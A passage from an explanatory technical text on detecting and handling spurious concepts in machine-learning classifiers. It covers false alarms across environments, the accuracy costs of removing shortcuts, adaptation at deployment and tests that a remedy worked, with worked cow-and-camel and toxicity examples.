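Freezing the language model kept the comparison clean, but developers commonly retrain the whole model, and a network with millions of adjustable weights has more ways to satisfy IRM's penalty while still using a shortcut. Dranker and colleagues found small gains with a fully trainable BERT, which suggests that results from a frozen model may not carry over, although their shortcuts and data also differed.

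Grunenwald and colleagues also designed all their environments to expose the shortcut and kept the classes balanced. Their results do not show how IRM would perform with environments such as hospitals or time periods, where the shortcut may barely vary and the label frequencies may change. They did not compare IRM with other methods, such as Group DRO and JTT, which might have done as well or better on the same data.

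Two studies applied invariance directly to language models. Peyrard and colleagues (2022) changed the language-modelling objective and saw clearer benefits when removing a known bias than when training on broad, mixed collections of text. Zhou and colleagues (2023) altered the words that signal a demographic group and added an invariance penalty during fine-tuning. This reduced stereotyped associations while preserving performance on the main task, but they had to name the bias in advance.

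## Deciding whether to stop using an unstable concept

A sound concept can fail the comparison across environments because the environments may differ in other ways, so an analyst has to rule out false alarms before choosing a remedy. A model that stops using a spurious concept can also become less accurate.

### Four kinds of false alarm

The table shows four ways a sound concept can look unstable, besides the omitted causes described earlier. The last row shows grass, which is still unstable after every check. In the first and third rows, predictive power is the chance of a positive label given the concept. In the other rows, it is the concept's agreement with the label.

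| What differs between the environments | Predictive power before the check | Check | Predictive power after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common positives are | 90%, 50% | Give both labels equal weight | 90%, 90% |
| How many labels are wrong | 86%, 74% | Have the same people relabel a sample | 90%, 90% |
| What the reviews are about | 74%, 38% | Compare film reviews with film reviews | 80%, 80% |
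| How well the detector works | 72.5%, 60% | Label the concept by hand | 75%, 75% |
| How often grass goes with cows | 80%, 90% | All four | 80%, 90% |

In the first row, the concept's predictive power changes because label frequency differs between the environments. The concept is present in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives in both. If half of 1,000 examples in the first environment are positive, the concept appears in 450 positives and 50 negatives, so an example with the concept has a 90% chance of being positive. If only a tenth of 1,000 examples in the second are positive, it appears in 90 positives and 90 negatives, and the chance is 50%. Weighting each positive in the second environment by 5 and each negative by 5/9 makes the labels equally common and restores the 90%.

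*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that if label frequencies differ between two environments, no transformation of the inputs can give features and labels the same joint distribution in both, because it leaves the label frequencies unchanged. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that in such cases a strict invariance penalty may stop a classifier from making the adjustment that each environment needs.

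Weighting the classes equally is the right check only if the label causes the concept, as a tumour causes a shadow. Suppose instead that annotators label what they see, and that in both environments they call 90% of images with the concept positive and 10% of those without it. If the concept appears in half the images in the first environment and a tenth in the second, equal weighting leaves the positive share of images with the concept at 90% in the first but raises it to 98% in the second, which makes a stable concept look unstable.

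*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives a simple test for the causal direction between image and label, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same, but a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on the same picture might change. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

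**Labelling.** In the second row, the concept agrees with the correct label 90% of the time in both environments, but 5% of the recorded labels are wrong in one environment and 20% in the other. When the two labels are equally common, random label errors reduce every concept's lead over chance (50%) by the same factor. This concept's lead falls from 36 points to 24, and a weaker concept's might fall from 18 to 12. If every concept's lead shrinks by the same factor, label errors are the likely cause.

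A difference in labelling rules can affect just one concept, for example if only one hospital counts faint shadows as pneumonia. Relabelling is then the only reliable check, and the annotators should not know which environment each example came from. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to such differences except recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

**Interaction.** The concept in the third row is the word "unpredictable", which is praise for a film but a complaint about a car. At each of two online shops, 80% of film reviews with the word are positive, compared with 20% of car reviews with it. Films account for 90% of the reviews containing the word at one shop and 30% at the other, so the word's overall predictive power differs greatly between the shops, even though it is stable within each product type.

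Some spurious concepts also become stable within groups. Grey hair predicted disease in the earlier example only because both become more common with age. Among old people, 30% have the disease whether or not their hair is grey. So the analyst should also check that the concept still predicts the label within the groups, as "unpredictable" does and grey hair does not. Trying many groupings will eventually make a real difference seem to vanish by chance, so the analyst should confirm the result on fresh examples.

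The edge of a breast mass is a sound concept because radiologists use it to judge whether the mass is cancer. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a model's AUROC for detecting types of edge was 0.95 at the hospital that supplied its training data. It fell to 0.63 at a second site and 0.70 at a third, where only spiky edges could be scored. The model still used the mass rather than the surrounding tissue, so a background shortcut does not explain the fall.

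The cause is hard to isolate because the sites differed in many other ways. One radiologist labelled all the edges at the first hospital, while several labelled them elsewhere. The scanners also varied, and the share of malignant cases ranged from about a quarter to over 99%. Hand labels would show whether the detector was at fault only if the same readers labelled images from every site.

### What removal can cost

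Even a truly spurious concept can be worth keeping, because the sound concepts may be too noisy to predict well alone, and methods for erasing a concept can damage the sound ones. Khani and Liang (2020) found in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removal can reduce accuracy even without either problem, when there are too few examples to determine the model.

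In their smallest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for a fixed number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it doesn't show how y depends on z₂. Among the linear models that fit it, training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

- Without s, that model is 2z₁, which gives z₂ a weight of 0.
- With s, it is z₁ + s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s contains αz₂, this model in effect predicts 2z₁ + αz₂.

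The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with the spurious feature is exactly right when α is 2, but has twice the error of the model without it when α is −2. Khani and Liang prove that the relation between s and y alone is not enough to determine which model is better, even when the two are statistically independent in both training and test data.

They then trained networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise lipstick, with a record of whether the person wore earrings as the spurious feature.

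| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings record | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the concept lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points. The first model was also fragile, and its accuracy fell to 66.7% when the researchers set the earrings record to whichever value hurt accuracy more. But the photographs still showed the earrings, so the other models may have kept using them.

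Self-training recovered most of the lost point. The model with the earrings record labelled 50,000 more photographs, and a model without the record then learned from both those labels and the original ones. More labelled data also narrows the gap, as Khani and Liang showed with digits.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. When Khani and Liang removed a record of hair colour, the loss from misleading earrings records grew from 15.4 points to 16.8. The change is small, but it is a reason to retest the remaining suspect concepts after any removal.

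### Learning the new relation without labels

A model can keep using an unstable concept if it relearns how the concept relates to the label in each new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) describes a way to do this without labels from that environment. The method uses a stable predictor to guess the labels, learns how the unstable concept relates to those guesses, and corrects for the guesses' known error rate.

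The cows and camels show how this works. In the third country, only 10% of the animals on grass are cows, but nobody has labelled the photographs. Body shape is right 75% of the time, so let each guess be the animal that the shape suggests. Of the animals on grass, 30% are then guessed to be cows (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). The correction is

P(cow | grass) = (P(guess is cow | grass) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

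where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the guesses for camels and cows. This gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.10, the true figure. The classifier now treats grass as strong evidence for a camel and is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone.

The stable predictor only needs to beat chance, though a weak one requires more unlabelled data. Its relation to the label must hold in the new environment, and its probabilities must be accurate. Errors from the stable and unstable features must also be independent given the label. On the coloured digits, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test data. Gains were smaller on PACS, at about two percentage points for sketches. On tumour slides from several hospitals, all methods did about equally well.

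A change in label frequencies can break the first condition. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) instead estimate from unlabelled data how often each combination of label and spurious attribute now occurs, and adjust the classifier to match. They report better results than invariance methods and ERM, including on chest X-rays. Eastwood and colleagues object that this requires labels for the spurious attribute in training, which are rarely available, but an analyst who has just compared concepts across environments already has them.

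### Choosing concepts for each environment

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider what happens when some causes of the target are unrecorded. A non-causal variable can then stand in for a missing cause, and whether it helps depends on what has changed. Their method, EACS, works as follows:

1. Fit a predictor for each candidate set of variables on the pooled training data.
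2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses the summary to choose the predictor with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the rule.

In the paper's running example, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, where every term on the right has variance 1. C₁ is not recorded, so X is a useful stand-in for it. The table gives the mean squared errors of predictors fitted before any change.

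| Change in the new environment | Variance of X | Error using C₂ | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 added to X | 7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 added to C₁ | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |

If X is the only variable that can become noisier, its variance shows when to drop it. But the last two rows look identical without labels, because C₂ and X have the same joint distribution in both, even though X should be dropped in one and kept in the other. Zuo and Wang point out that no method based on unlabelled inputs can be right in both cases, so someone has to know which changes are plausible. The stand-in must also fail in some of the training environments.

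EACS had modest success on real data. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) accepted no set of variables, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. A model that let every coefficient vary with the day's summary did best, at 30.37.

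Such flexibility can make predictions much worse. On census incomes, with states as environments, EACS had an error of 0.6140 and ordinary regression 0.6165, a small difference compared with the variation between groups of states. The flexible model did as well as EACS when it learned its own summary, but with a fixed summary its error rose to 1.18, mainly because it extrapolated wildly for Alaska.

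### The case for discarding

All these adaptation methods need a batch of inputs from the new environment, so a classifier that receives one photograph at a time from an unknown place has to use a fixed rule. Zuo and Wang note that, with additive noise, a predictor based on all the causes has the lowest worst-case error if the other variables can shift freely. If the shifts are limited, another predictor may do better.

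The choice therefore depends on whether the average or the worst case matters more. Relying on grass gives 85% accuracy in places like the training countries and 10% where the correlation is reversed, while relying on shape gives 75% everywhere. Grass has the higher average accuracy as long as the correlation is reversed in fewer than about 13% of places. If 10% accuracy is unacceptable anywhere, shape is better no matter how rare those places are.

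Fairness can be a reason to discard a concept even if adaptation would make it accurate. A toxicity filter that learns how often the word "gay" accompanies abuse on each website still treats a harmless comment differently because it contains that word. But removing a concept can also harm people. When Khani and Liang hid identity terms from a toxicity classifier, its accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, while its accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. The classifier stopped penalising some gay people for describing themselves, but it missed more comments that may have been abusing them.

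### Matching the remedy to the situation

| Action | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collect balanced data | Examples that contradict the shortcut exist and labels are affordable | Another shortcut takes over |
| Reweight the data | Every combination of concept and label is reasonably common | A few rare examples dominate training |
| Edit the inputs | The concept can change without changing the correct label | The edits leave traces that become new shortcuts |
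| Penalise instability | The concept is hard to isolate, but the environments differ clearly | The penalty misses the shortcut or weakens sound concepts |
| Adapt at deployment | Unlabelled batches arrive from one environment at a time | A harmful change looks like a harmless one |
| Leave the concept alone | It was a false alarm, the model does not use it, or conditions will stay the same | Conditions change later |

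If only label frequencies have changed, the concept should stay. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) shows that the loss can be corrected by weighting each training example by its label's frequency in the new environment divided by that label's frequency in training. If the new frequencies are unknown, its method uses weights that limit the worst-case loss. Castro and colleagues suggest taking the new frequencies from an epidemiological study or estimating them from a trained model's pattern of errors.

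Weighting against a shortcut instead makes the concept and the label independent in training. In the cow and camel data, 1,700 of the 2,000 photographs fit the stereotype and 300 do not, so each of the 300 needs 5.7 times the weight of each of the others. The weighted data are then about as informative as 1,020 equally weighted photographs. If no photographs contradict the shortcut, there are none to upweight, and the analyst has to collect or create some.

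Editing can mean pasting animals onto new backgrounds, mixing in concept images as Discover and Cure does, or replacing identity terms with a neutral token. For a model already in use, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduces SpuFix, which reduces an ImageNet classifier's dependence on known harmful features without retraining or new labels.

### Checking that the remedy worked

The most direct check is to change only the suspect concept in held-out inputs and see how the predictions change. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with an image generator whose internal settings control attributes such as glasses or skin colour. They call a feature spurious if it is irrelevant to the task and changing it can shift the score for a class by more than a set threshold:

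|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ

Here x and x′ are the images before and after the change, and F is the model's score for the class. Changing someone's glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows, so it helps to make a control edit of similar size to something harmless. The analyst should also edit a sound concept, because a model whose score never changes would pass the test for the spurious one.

For text, the actor-name experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues is a good template. The ordinary model was 29.6 points less accurate with misleading names than with helpful ones, and a strong invariance penalty cut this gap to 5.5 points.

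Unedited images can provide a further check. *Spurious Features Everywhere* looks for real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object. For the cow classifier, these would be photographs of empty pastures, which it should not confidently label as cows.

The last step is to test the model in an environment that wasn't used to detect the concept or choose the remedy. Passing the editing test doesn't guarantee good accuracy there. At new sites, the breast-mass model still focused on the right part of the image but recognised edges much less well.

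### From flag to action

Suppose the cow and camel classifier is for a phone app that people anywhere will use, one photograph at a time. With 1,000 images per country, the comparison flags grass because its agreement with the label rises from 80% to 90% between countries.

Each country has equal numbers of cows and camels, so label frequency does not explain the change in how well grass predicts cows. Random label errors would also have changed the figure for body shape, but it stays at 75%. An interaction with shape does not explain the change either, because the share of cows among animals on grass rises from 92% to 96% for cow-shaped animals and from 57% to 75% for camel-shaped ones. If the difference also remains after relabelling a sample and marking the grass by hand, then grass is unstable, and it is also spurious because a cow standing on sand is still a cow.

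To find out whether the model uses grass, the analyst swaps grass and sand in held-out photographs. The ERM classifier relies on the grass whenever the two concepts predict different labels, so clean edits change every answer, which shows that grass is a shortcut. The app receives single photographs from unknown places, so it can't adapt, and 10% accuracy in some countries would be unacceptable. The analyst has 300 photographs in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, and therefore reweights the data and retrains the model.

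The same edits should now change few answers, while replacing the animal should still change most of them. Accuracy in the third country, which the analyst has held out, should be close to 75%. If it is 60%, either the model now relies on another shortcut or body shape is harder to recognise there, and the analyst has to repeat the checks on the remaining concepts.

A wildlife survey that receives thousands of photographs from one country at a time could reasonably keep grass as an input. It could use body shape to relearn what grass predicts in each country and reach 90% accuracy, compared with the app's 75%.
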